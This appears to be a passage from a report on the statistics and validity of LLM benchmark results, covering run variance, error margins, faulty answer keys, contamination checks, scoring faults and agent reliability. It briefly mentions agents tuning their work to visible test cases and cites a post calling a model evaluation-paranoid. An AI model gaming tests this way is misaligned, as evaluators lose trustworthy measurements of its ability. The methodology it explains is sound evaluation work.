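The paper's headline gap of "up to 70%", from a college mathematics task, is between the share of questions a model answered correctly in at least one run and the share it answered correctly in every run. No two runs differed in accuracy by that much. On some tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 points.

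The wording of the responses varied more than the answers did. GPT-4o never produced the same text all ten times for any Ruin Names item, but its answer stayed the same on 95.2% of them. Longer responses tended to be less stable. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3 8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations, its output never varied, which fits Thinking Machines' explanation. All five models date from 2024 or earlier.

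### Reruns of newer models

Newer models also change their results on individual items while their averages barely change. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 computer-use tasks. The model scored 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome, half from pass to fail and half from fail to pass. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026), a test of physics software skills, ran ten models five times each. The average score had a standard deviation of only 1.3 points, but 49 of the 280 model-task pairs passed on some runs and failed on others.

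Small models can be much less consistent across repeated runs than larger ones. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) reports that models with 2 to 8 billion parameters answered only about 50% to 80% of multiple-choice questions consistently.

*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) shows how much consistency can differ between recent models with similar average scores. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of auditing tasks that each passed on every try.

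| Model | 1 try | 2 tries | 4 tries | 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40 | 28 | 17 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29 | 21 | 17 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 29 | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28 | 22 | 19 | 18 |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had the same average, but GLM-5.2 passed 16% of the tasks all eight times, while Kimi K3 did so on almost none. GPT-5.6 Terra led Gemini 3.8 Flash by 12 points on one try and trailed it by 11 on eight. The tasks are specialized, so these models might not show the same pattern on BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

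Model scores vary between runs, so rankings based on a single run are unreliable. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran 12 models 30 times on each of six tasks, none of them from BIG-bench. On a question-answering task, o4-mini beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of paired runs, so a single run of each would have reversed their order or tied them about one time in eight. In a separate test, lowering the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation between runs.

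Only 0.6% of the variation in the models' item scores came from whole runs being better or worse than others, while 26.7% had no identified cause. That unexplained share would include random changes on single items, so the 0.6% figure doesn't mean that the models answered consistently.

Scores vary more between runs when a test has few questions. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each on mathematics tests and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. On a 30-question test, the standard deviation can't exceed about 9 points if the model's answers are independent, so the highest figures may describe the gap between the best and worst runs. Even so, several published improvements to a 1.5-billion-parameter model were no larger than the original model's variation between runs.

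Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small, which would cut a standard deviation of 9 points to about 3. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) cautions that even two sets of five runs can lead to different conclusions.

### The margin of error

Repeated runs can't show whether a test happened to contain questions that suited the model. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible items. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* items correctly in one run, then

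standard error = √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error on either side.

| Test | Items | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 30 | 17.9 points | 10.7 points |
| One BIG-Bench Extra Hard task | 200 | 6.9 points | 4.2 points |
| BBEH Mini | 460 | 4.6 points | 2.7 points |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 4,520 | 1.5 points | 0.9 points |

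A model that scores 50% on one task could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 43% to 57%, so small differences between its scores on different tasks are weak evidence of real differences in accuracy.

More runs reduce this margin only up to a point. As in Brittlebench, the variance has one part between items and one within them, and averaging over *K* runs divides only the within-item part by *K*. In Miller's example, the items' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the variance between items is 1/12 and the average variance within them is 1/6. For a 200-item task with these variances, four runs would reduce the margin from 6.9 points to 4.9, and no number of runs could bring it below 4.0.

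Lowering the temperature doesn't overcome this limit. If the items in Miller's example are true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero makes each one always right or always wrong. The variation between runs disappears, but the variance between items triples to 1/4, and further runs can't reduce it. Miller therefore advises testers not to change the temperature just to reduce noise.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, but models often get items on the same topic right or wrong together. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller allowed for questions that share a passage, the standard error was three times as large.

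The 1.5-point margin for BIG-Bench Extra Hard applies only to new items from the same 23 tasks. For a claim about other reasoning tasks, the sample size is 23 tasks, not 4,520 items. If a model's task scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their average is 20/√23, or 4.2 points, and the margin is about 8 points. This calculation still assumes that the designers chose the tasks at random, which they did not.

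A model can have a narrow margin of error around its average score and still be inconsistent on individual items. *Eureka* (2024) shows this with GPT-4 Turbo, whose results differed among three runs on 19.3% of the cases in one test.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Two models usually do well or badly on many of the same items. A paired comparison takes the difference between their scores on each item, which cancels out variation in difficulty that affects both.

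Suppose models A and B both take a 200-item task. Both are right on 102 items and both are wrong on 74. Only A is right on 18, and only B is right on 6. A scores 60% and B scores 54%. If a tester treats the scores as coming from separate tests, the 95% margin on the 6-point gap is 9.7 points, so the gap could easily be chance. A paired comparison depends on the 24 items where the models differ:

standard error = √[(0.09 + 0.03 − 0.06²) / 200] = 2.4 points

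The share of items that only A got right is 0.09, and the share that only B got right is 0.03, so the gap is 0.06, or 6 points. The margin of error falls to 4.7 points, so this gap is now statistically significant.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applied paired comparisons to more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, two typical models scoring around 50% would need to be 11 points apart for an unpaired test to detect the difference at the 5% level. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging helps because, in a paired comparison, random variation in the answers usually outweighs variation from the choice of questions.

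### Testing 23 tasks at once

A tester who compares two models on every BIG-Bench Extra Hard task makes 23 comparisons. If the models were equally good on every task, each comparison would still have a 5% chance of showing a significant difference at the 5% level. The tester would expect 23 × 0.05 = 1.15 false differences and have a 69% chance of seeing at least one.

To compare Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after training on puzzles, He and colleagues tested each task with a paired bootstrap, which keeps both models' results on each item together when it resamples the items. Their 1% threshold lowers the expected number of false differences to 0.23 and the chance of at least one to 21%. The trained model was better on six tasks, far more than chance would produce.

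The result on the single task where it was worse is less certain, because both models were also tested against two simple baselines. That makes at least 115 tests, enough to expect about one false difference at a 1% significance threshold. The stricter Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 23 tests and an overall error rate of 5%, the difference on each task would need a p-value below about 0.2%.

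Training may still have affected the 16 tasks that showed no significant difference. Wang's rule of thumb is that a paired comparison with one run per model has about the same standard error as a single model's score. That is 2.1 points for a 200-item task at 10% accuracy, so a gain would have to reach about 5.5 points to be significant at the 1% level. He et al. averaged four runs, which lowers this threshold somewhat, but gains below it could still go undetected.

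They also published an error of ±0.4 points for each model's overall score. The baseline that always gives the most common answer has an error of ±0.5. Its answers never change between runs, so these errors must include chance variation in which items the test contains.

The same problem arises when a leaderboard compares many models, since even six models make 15 pairs. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) analyzed six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions and concluded that claims that one model ranks above another are sound only if the analysis compares the models question by question and corrects for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that does both.

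### Repeatable and wrong

A model can give the same wrong answer every time. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, separates this case with a simple sum:

same answer every time = right every time + same wrong answer every time

In an extreme case from Atil and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo had no solved examples in its prompt. It gave the same answer in all ten runs on 91.6% of the Geometric Shapes items, but it was right every time on only 13.6%. It therefore gave the same wrong answer ten times on 78% of the items. GPT-4o, with solved examples, gave the same answer in all ten runs on only 63.2% of the items but was far more accurate.

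A model that relies on a shortcut can also give consistent answers across runs. For example, a model that identifies triangles by counting line commands would be right on the standard items every time. And if the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer on every run will be marked wrong every time, and more runs won't reveal the error in the key.

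## Audits of the questions, the answer keys and the scoring

Researchers have to inspect the test itself to find wrong answer keys and scoring programs that mark correct answers wrong. A faulty test can make a steady model look brittle or hide real failures.

### Wrong answer keys

When leading models reach about 95% on a benchmark, developers often blame the remaining errors on the benchmark and stop using it. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked this assumption on fifteen older benchmarks, three of them BIG-bench tasks. They gave each question to several models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One removed problem mentions ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty later.

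They then compared the models' errors before and after the cleaning. The table shows the three BIG-bench tasks and three mathematics benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Questions removed | Share of model errors due to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical Deduction, three objects (BIG-bench) | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Object Counting (BIG-bench) | 200 | 9 | 24% |
| Navigate (BIG-bench) | 200 | 0 | 0% |
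| SVAMP | 300 | 27 | 77% |
| GSM8K | 300 | 26 | 48% |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 5% |

The audited BIG-bench tasks had few faults because programs had generated them, and most or all of the errors on them were the models' own. This doesn't show that the rest of the suite has as few faults, since tasks about humor or sarcasm depend on human judgments that no program can check.

Models still performed unevenly on the cleaned tests. On the 191 remaining Object Counting questions, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview made 15 errors, while the August 2024 version of GPT-4o made none.

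After removing the false errors, Vendrow and colleagues looked for patterns in the real ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro and two other models often named the first of two events when a question asked which happened second. On new questions of this form, all three answered wrong more than 85% of the time, while some other models had no trouble.

In another problem, a school needs six-seat buses for 67 classes of 66 students, which comes to exactly 737 buses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet calculated 737, then rounded up to 738 because there can't be a fraction of a bus. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number, and less often on others. This is brittleness in a narrow sense, because whether the answer is prime should make no difference. Errors in the answer key would have made the pattern hard to notice.

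This kind of audit misses a wrong key if every model gives the same wrong answer as the key. Disagreements between the models and the key also need careful checking, because they are weak evidence that the key is wrong. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the key. An automated checker with web search examined 998 of these, confirming 238 wrong keys and rejecting 653 flags.

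### When the model corrects the key

On hard problems, a strong model can be more accurate than the people who wrote the answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several of them, and each apparent failure lowered its score by two percentage points. When the researchers consulted the experts who had supplied these problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the corrections, 49 of the model's 50 answers were right (98%).

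The one remaining failure may also be partly due to the question. It asks for the differential equation behind a given curve, and the intended solution involves a play on the terms in the prompt. None of the five agents solved it.

The researchers also found two prompts that didn't fully specify the mathematical conventions, so they accepted the ones the agents had chosen. An agent that made the same mistake as the expert could still have received credit, but this should be rare because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess.

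### Shortcuts in the questions

A question can have a correct answer key and still fail to test the intended skill. In Geometric Shapes, for example, a model could identify triangles by counting three line commands. An audit that looks for wrong answers won't find this fault, because the key is correct and models that use the shortcut also answer correctly.

A better check is to write a simple program that uses only the suspected cue. Suppose the cue identifies triangles, which make up 20% of the items, and the program guesses among the other ten shapes on the rest. It will score 28%, compared with 9% for guessing on every item. The difference is how many points a model could gain from the cue alone. Showing that a particular model uses the cue requires altered items where the cue points to the wrong answer.

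### BIG-bench's canary string

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. To help prevent it, BIG-bench's files include a canary string, a unique sequence of hexadecimal digits. Developers could search their training data for the string and discard any document that contained it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* explains that other benchmarks later built their own strings around this one, so a filter for BIG-bench would catch their files too.

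BIG-bench's canary string keeps the benchmark out of training data only if developers filter for it. In 2023, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally mixed parts of BIG-bench into GPT-4's training data, and it left the suite out of the model's reported results. Google chooses not to filter by canary string and relies on other ways of removing benchmark data, according to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*. The post lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 among the models that can reproduce the string.

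The string has more than 10³⁶ possible values, so a model can't produce it by luck. A model that recites it without looking it up must have learned it from training data. But the string may have come from a source that contains no BIG-bench questions, such as a blog post about AI testing or another benchmark's files.

Google doesn't remove documents just because they contain the BIG-bench canary string, so Gemini 3 could have learned the string from pages that only discuss benchmarks. This weakens the argument in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, which infers that Google probably trained the model on a broad set of benchmark data because it reliably recites the string.

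A model that can't reproduce the canary string may still have been trained on the benchmark's questions. The model may not have memorized a string that appeared only a few times in its training data, and someone who copies a question to a forum will usually omit the string.

A model's ability to reproduce the contents of a benchmark's files is stronger evidence that they were in its training data. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports a test of 19 BIG-bench tasks on GPT-4-base, the version of GPT-4 before chat training. For several tasks, including Simple Arithmetic, the model reproduced large portions of the code exactly, so its training data very likely included text from those files. The test doesn't show whether the model had memorized the answers or how much its scores benefited.

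Even a model that reproduces a passage exactly might have learned it from quotations and partial copies, without being trained on the original file. In *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, Liu (2025) considers a model that completes a news article word for word, and asks what it means for a text to be in the training set.

### Other ways to detect contamination

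Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data, so they look for signs of contamination in its behavior. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) describes several such methods. In one, a tester gives the model a dataset's name and the start of an item, then checks whether the model can complete it. Others use the probabilities the model assigns to the words of a test, or the order of the test's items.

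The order test works because a benchmark's items usually have no natural sequence. A model that wasn't trained on the file should be no more likely to produce the items in their published order than in a random one. If a tester compares the published order with 99 random shuffles, the model would assign the published order the highest probability only 1% of the time by chance. The test can miss a model that was trained on the items in a different order or in reworded form, and it needs word probabilities that many companies don't provide.

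Another approach compares a model's accuracy on public questions with its accuracy on fresh ones of the same kind. If the fresh questions are equally hard, higher accuracy on the public ones suggests contamination. *CleanScore* (2026) shows that unfinished answers can spoil this comparison. In its audit, a length limit cut off 25.3% of the answers from OLMo-2-7B, a small open model. The estimated difference in accuracy was +1.5 points across all questions and −0.8 points across only those with complete answers. Depending on how the unfinished answers would have turned out, the difference could have been anywhere from −24.5 to +25.8 points.

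Keeping a test secret avoids the need to detect contamination afterward. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a trial in which outside groups test a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks. Encryption hides the questions from the company, so the company can't use them to improve the model before a test. This method can't help with BIG-bench, whose questions have been public for years.

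Keeping a test secret also makes errors in the answer key harder to find, because fewer people can check the answers. The physics test was unpublished, but its organizers could still compare the model's work with the experts' solutions. Chandra and colleagues couldn't rule out leaks, though, because some contributors had used AI tools to help solve their problems.

Contamination can make a model look sensitive to wording. A model that memorized the published questions may do worse on reworded versions even if rewording doesn't affect its reasoning. In that case the original score is too high, and the score on the reworded questions is a better estimate of the model's ability.

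### Answers that never reach the scorer

A model may get no credit for a correct answer if it runs out of space or writes the answer in an unexpected form. Running out of space caused most of the below-chance scores on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, and the 2026 rerun in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* shows how large the losses from both problems together can be. The last column of the table gives the highest possible accuracy, counting every output with no readable answer as correct.

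| Model | Score | No readable answer | Highest possible score | Median output, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 20.3% | 4.3% | 24.6% | 2,091 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 17.2% | 34.9% | 52.1% | 7,458 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 7.9% | 42.9% | 50.8% | 2,076 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 20.2% | 49.6% | 69.8% | 17,043 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.1% | 58.3% | 77.4% | 19,316 |

Llama-3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B have nearly the same score, but Llama's is much more informative. Llama's true accuracy under this setup must be between 20.3% and 24.6%, while the range for GPT-OSS is 58 points wide. GPT-OSS was right on 46% of its readable outputs, compared with 21% for Llama. That comparison probably overstates GPT-OSS's advantage, because models tend to finish easier problems more often.

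Long outputs probably explain some of the losses, but they can't explain all of them. Llama-3.1 8B's outputs were about as short as Llama-3.3 70B's, but ten times as many had no readable answer.

Missing answers may also explain why GPT-OSS looked so consistent over eight tries. If the program repeatedly fails to read a model's answers to an item, the item counts as wrong every time, even if the answers vary.

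The published scores for this suite may include similar losses. For Llama-3.1 8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B, the rerun's adjusted harmonic means were within one point of the original results. This makes it unlikely that the rerun's setup was unusually bad, although it doesn't prove that the same outputs failed in both runs.

A widely used scoring program for BIG-bench Hard looked for the phrase "So the answer is", and in 2023 it was already missing correct answers that were worded differently. For multiple-choice tasks, *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023) instead took the last word of the response as the answer. This recovers an answer such as "answer: (B)", but it would still miss "(B) is correct".

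### Longer output limits

Raising the output limit is a simple way to check whether a model only needed more space. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), raising the limit from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens reduced the share of outputs with no readable answer from 9.8% to 3.3%, so the shorter limit had caused most of those failures. A short limit can therefore lower the average score, but here it barely changed which problems the test identified as hard. The lists of hard problems under the two limits overlapped by 90%, slightly more than the 88% overlap between two runs with the same limit.

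Raising the token limit made less difference in *GVS5H* (2026), which tested models on coding problems. Qwen3.8-27B hit a limit of 128,000 tokens in 150 of 500 runs. Nearly doubling the limit reduced this only to 124 runs and raised the score from 66.8% to 70.0%. GPT-5.6 Terra never hit the original limit. Qwen's trouble finishing therefore came mostly from the model's own weakness when working in one long attempt, rather than from the token limit.

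The same model scored 92.4% when a managing program split the work over several calls and started a fresh round after a cutoff. The model could evidently solve most of the problems, but often not in a single attempt. This setup also called the model more times, so part of the gain may come from the extra work.

Publishing the number of lost answers lets readers judge their effect. *GTA* (2026), a test of reasoning about networks, reports that the limit cut off 1.2% of outputs and that the program failed to find an answer in 0.8%. These losses are too small to explain the 7.0-point gap between two versions of its system on the easier problems. On the harder problems, the gap was 3.8 points and the limit cut off 2.1% of outputs, which could account for about half the gap if most of those outputs came from one version.

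### How the test setup changes scores

Berriche and colleagues found that a single choice in the scoring or setup could change a score by more than 80 points. They ran ten models on 48,662 questions and checked each stage of the evaluation, from the prompt to the final average.

On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 31B scored 45.7% when a program searched its written responses for an answer, and 86.6% when the program took the option to which the model gave the highest probability. Qwen3.6 35B scored 85.9% on written responses and 59.2% on probabilities. Switching from written responses to probabilities therefore turned a 40-point lead for Qwen into a 27-point lead for Gemma. Neither method is simply the correct one, so a ranking based on only one of them is weak evidence of which model knows more.

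Other differences came from plain mistakes in the setup.

| Benchmark and model | Fault | Score with the fault | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | The output limit was five tokens, but the server required at least 16 and rejected every request | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | The program stopped the model at its first line break, before it had answered | 0% | 85.9% |
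| CTI-Bench, Gemma-4 | The score ignored unreadable answers, leaving only two of 1,000 | 100% | 70.9% |

The 0.3% for GPT-5.4 came from stray letters in the server's error messages that happened to match the answer key. The CTI-Bench fault raised the model's score because only two answers were readable and counted, and both were correct. Counting all 1,000 questions would have given 0.2%, which is just as misleading. Rerunning the test with a setup that could read the model's answers gave the 70.9%.

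Published descriptions often don't match the code researchers run. The CyberMetric paper specifies random sampling, but its released code effectively makes the model choose the most probable token each time. For one small security model, switching between the two methods changed the result on 274 of 500 questions and moved the score by 40 points. Across the eight benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues couldn't reproduce 44 of 72 settings from the documentation alone.

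They then ran all the models under one standard setup. Nine of the ten moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. These results cover only cybersecurity tests, and other researchers might have chosen a different standard setup. The effects may differ in size on BIG-bench, but any suite that extracts answers from text can have the same kinds of fault.

### Measurement fault or real limit

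Lost points are a measurement fault if the model regains them when the tester fixes the setup without helping it answer the question. GPT-5.4's score on SecEval is the clearest case, because the server rejected the requests before any question reached the model. If the problem is in the scoring, the tester can apply a corrected rule to the saved responses, which isolates the rule's effect because the responses don't change. A new output limit or prompt requires new responses, so run-to-run variation can account for some of the difference in score.

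On one physics problem, Claude Opus 5.5 repeatedly hit its output limit when it had web access, but it solved the problem without web access. Each agent ran only once under each condition, so the difference could be due to web access or to chance variation between runs.

Whether a formatting error counts as a real failure depends on what the test is for. None of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks was designed to test whether models follow a format, so Berriche and colleagues gave credit for correct answers in other forms. The same errors would be real failures for a company whose software can read only one format.

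A score from an adapted setup is harder to interpret because the setup may handle part of the task for the model. This may explain some of the 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on the adapted and standard setups of ARC-AGI-3. The standard score is better for comparing models because every model is tested under the same conditions, and it better indicates how a model will perform for someone who won't adapt the setup.

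To explain the gap, a tester would need to change one feature of the setup at a time. If the score recovers when the only change is to give the model the game's information in a form it can read, the standard setup caused the gap. If the score recovers only when another program tracks earlier moves, the model has a real limit when it works alone, although the combined system does not.

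## What reviews of benchmarks and experience in use add

The largest Gemma 4 model scored about 75% on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard in 2026. A developer who concludes from such a score that a model reasons well in general could be wrong even if the score is accurate, because the conclusion depends on several assumptions. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

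### From a score to a claim

Each claim in the table is broader than the one above it and needs a further assumption.

| Claim | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| The model solved 75% of these items | The answer key is right, and the scoring program reads the answers correctly |
| It would solve about 75% of new items from the same tasks | It didn't learn these items in training, and they are typical of their tasks |
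| It would do so for other users | The score holds up under other wordings, on other runs and in the product people use |
| It solves these items by reasoning | Recall and shortcuts aren't enough to solve them |
| It would do about as well on other reasoning tasks | The 23 tasks are a fair sample of reasoning |
| It reasons well in general | No large failures hide behind the average, and 75% is good by some stated standard, such as human scores |

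Earlier evidence is relevant to all six rows, but the fifth row is especially weak for this suite. The suite's tasks are based on those of BIG-bench Hard, which were never a balanced sample of reasoning, and adding more items to each task wouldn't fix that.

*OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, shows how much a score can drop when new cases differ from familiar ones. Agents, models that carry out a task over many steps, could check their work on a set of provided cases before being tested on hidden ones. Three of the strongest models averaged 64 on the provided cases and 48 on the hidden ones. In five of the nine tasks where both sets were of the same kind, the gap was at most 3.1 points. The gap was larger when the hidden cases tested something new. Some of it may come from agents tuning their work to the cases they could see, which can't happen in an ordinary question-and-answer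 suite.

### Whether reasoning tests measure reasoning

Tests that measure the same ability should rank models in a similar order, and tests of different abilities should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, keeping 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as well as they did with other reasoning tests.

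They also hid a fifth of the models' answers and predicted them in two ways, giving each model either one ability level for a pair of benchmarks or a separate level for each benchmark. They measured the accuracy of the predictions by the chance that a right answer gets a higher prediction than a wrong one. Separate levels raised this chance by 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests, so the two reasoning tests were no more alike than the reasoning test and the knowledge test.

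Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, using the same scoring format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as measuring the same ability did. Most of the effect of format came from tests that use a language model as the grader.

BBQ, a test of social bias, seems to measure reasoning instead. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the question doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores also rank models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do.

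These results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability, because the open models in the sample ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and larger models tend to be better at most things. Height and vocabulary likewise rise together among children aged 5 to 15, although they are separate traits. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found this problem in BIG-bench Hard, where the main common factor behind the subtask scores appeared to reflect model size. A statistical model that treated size as one influence on several abilities fit the scores better and was more accurate on tests not used to fit it. A high score on a reasoning suite is therefore good evidence that a model is strong, but weaker evidence that its strength comes from reasoning in particular.

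### A review of 445 benchmarks

Few benchmark designers check such assumptions. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini left 522. A team of 29 experts read those, chose the 445, and answered 21 questions about each.

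Some of the answers involved judgment, and when two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. The percentages below are therefore approximate. They describe the field as a whole, not any single suite.

- 78.2% of the papers defined the ability they set out to test. Reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the papers had a widely accepted one.
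- 61.2% treated the ability as a combination of several smaller ones.
- 12.3% took their items only from data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 16.0% reported uncertainty or used a statistical test to compare models.
- 53.4% gave evidence that their benchmark measured what they intended.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark designers should define the ability they want to test, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, choose representative items, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyze errors, and justify the link between the test and the ability. Their checklist for these recommendations includes measuring each component of an ability separately and testing several versions of the same question.

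As an example, Bean and colleagues apply the checklist to GSM8K. Its creators defined the task clearly, wrote new problems and repeated their runs. But a model can reason correctly on GSM8K and still be marked wrong because of an arithmetic error. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with an expression such as 12 × 7 + 5, which a program then evaluates. They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but that using it as evidence of logical reasoning needs further justification.

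By the same checklist, BIG-Bench Extra Hard reports its components well, since it publishes a score for every task. It is worse at keeping unrelated skills from affecting scores, because a model can lose many points for unreadable answers.

### Saturation and faulty questions

Even a valid test may not stay useful for long. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that leading models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts built to be hard for AI. On MMLU-Pro, the 15 best models of early 2026 scored between 87.0% and 91.2%.

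A large benchmark can distinguish models whose scores are close. MMLU-Pro has more than 12,000 questions, so the margin of error on a score of 90% is only about half a point. The test can therefore separate the first model from the fifteenth, but a 4-point lead has little practical meaning if the remaining errors come mostly from faulty questions.

The report also gives rates of invalid questions, from 2% on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K, but these are probably not rates for the whole benchmarks. The chart behind them labels the measure "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If so, reviewers confirmed 21 faulty questions in GSM8K. Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 of 300 GSM8K questions in their audit, which suggests a rate nearer 9%.

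### The same model in a chatbot

Researchers usually test a model through its API, which lets a program send it text directly. Most people use a chatbot, which adds hidden instructions and other software around the model. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions through both the API and the chatbot between March and May 2026. They tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, five times each, with web search and other tools switched off where possible.

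Accuracy was 3.4 points lower on average in the chatbots than through the API. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the chatbots. The largest accuracy gap for GPT-5.4 Thinking was 19 points, on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense language understanding.

The order of the seven systems also changed between the two channels, with an average rank correlation of only 0.52. Much of the reordering came from near-ties. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on a knowledge test where they ranged from 12% to 63%.

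Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chatbots' behavior through the API. Adding published copies of the hidden instructions made the answers about as inconsistent as the chatbots' but didn't close the accuracy gap. Changing the temperature had no significant effect. The companies don't reveal exactly which model versions the chatbots and the API use, so part of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models.

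### Whether reliability keeps up with accuracy

A user who relies on an agent needs to know how consistently it performs as well as how often it succeeds. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and deliberately made some tools fail.

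Their overall score is the average of three parts:

reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) / 3

Consistency measures how similar the outcomes, actions and costs of repeated runs are. For outcomes, each task scores (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. A task with five successes in five runs scores 1, one with four scores 0.36 and one with three scores 0.04. Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. Robustness is the share of its accuracy that the agent keeps under rewording, new formats and faults.

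They found that reliability rose only slightly over 24 months while accuracy climbed steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did worse when the instructions were only reworded.

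The tracker's figures for five of the 15 agents show that the comparison is less simple than the headline.

| Rank by reliability | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 50.3% | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 27.6% | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
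| 15 | 16.7% | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

The least accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.80, nearly as high as that of the best agents, because it fails the same tasks every time. An agent that improves from almost always failing to succeeding half the time will usually score lower on consistency. Predictability has the opposite problem, in that it tends to rise whenever accuracy does, because an agent that always reports complete confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy.

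Accuracy and reliability are closely correlated across all 15 agents (0.92). Reliability grows slowly partly because robustness was already near its maximum for most agents. The first-ranked agent's failure rate is 70% lower than the last-ranked agent's, and its distance from perfect reliability is 58% smaller. By this measure, reliability still lags behind accuracy, but by much less than a graph of the raw scores suggests.

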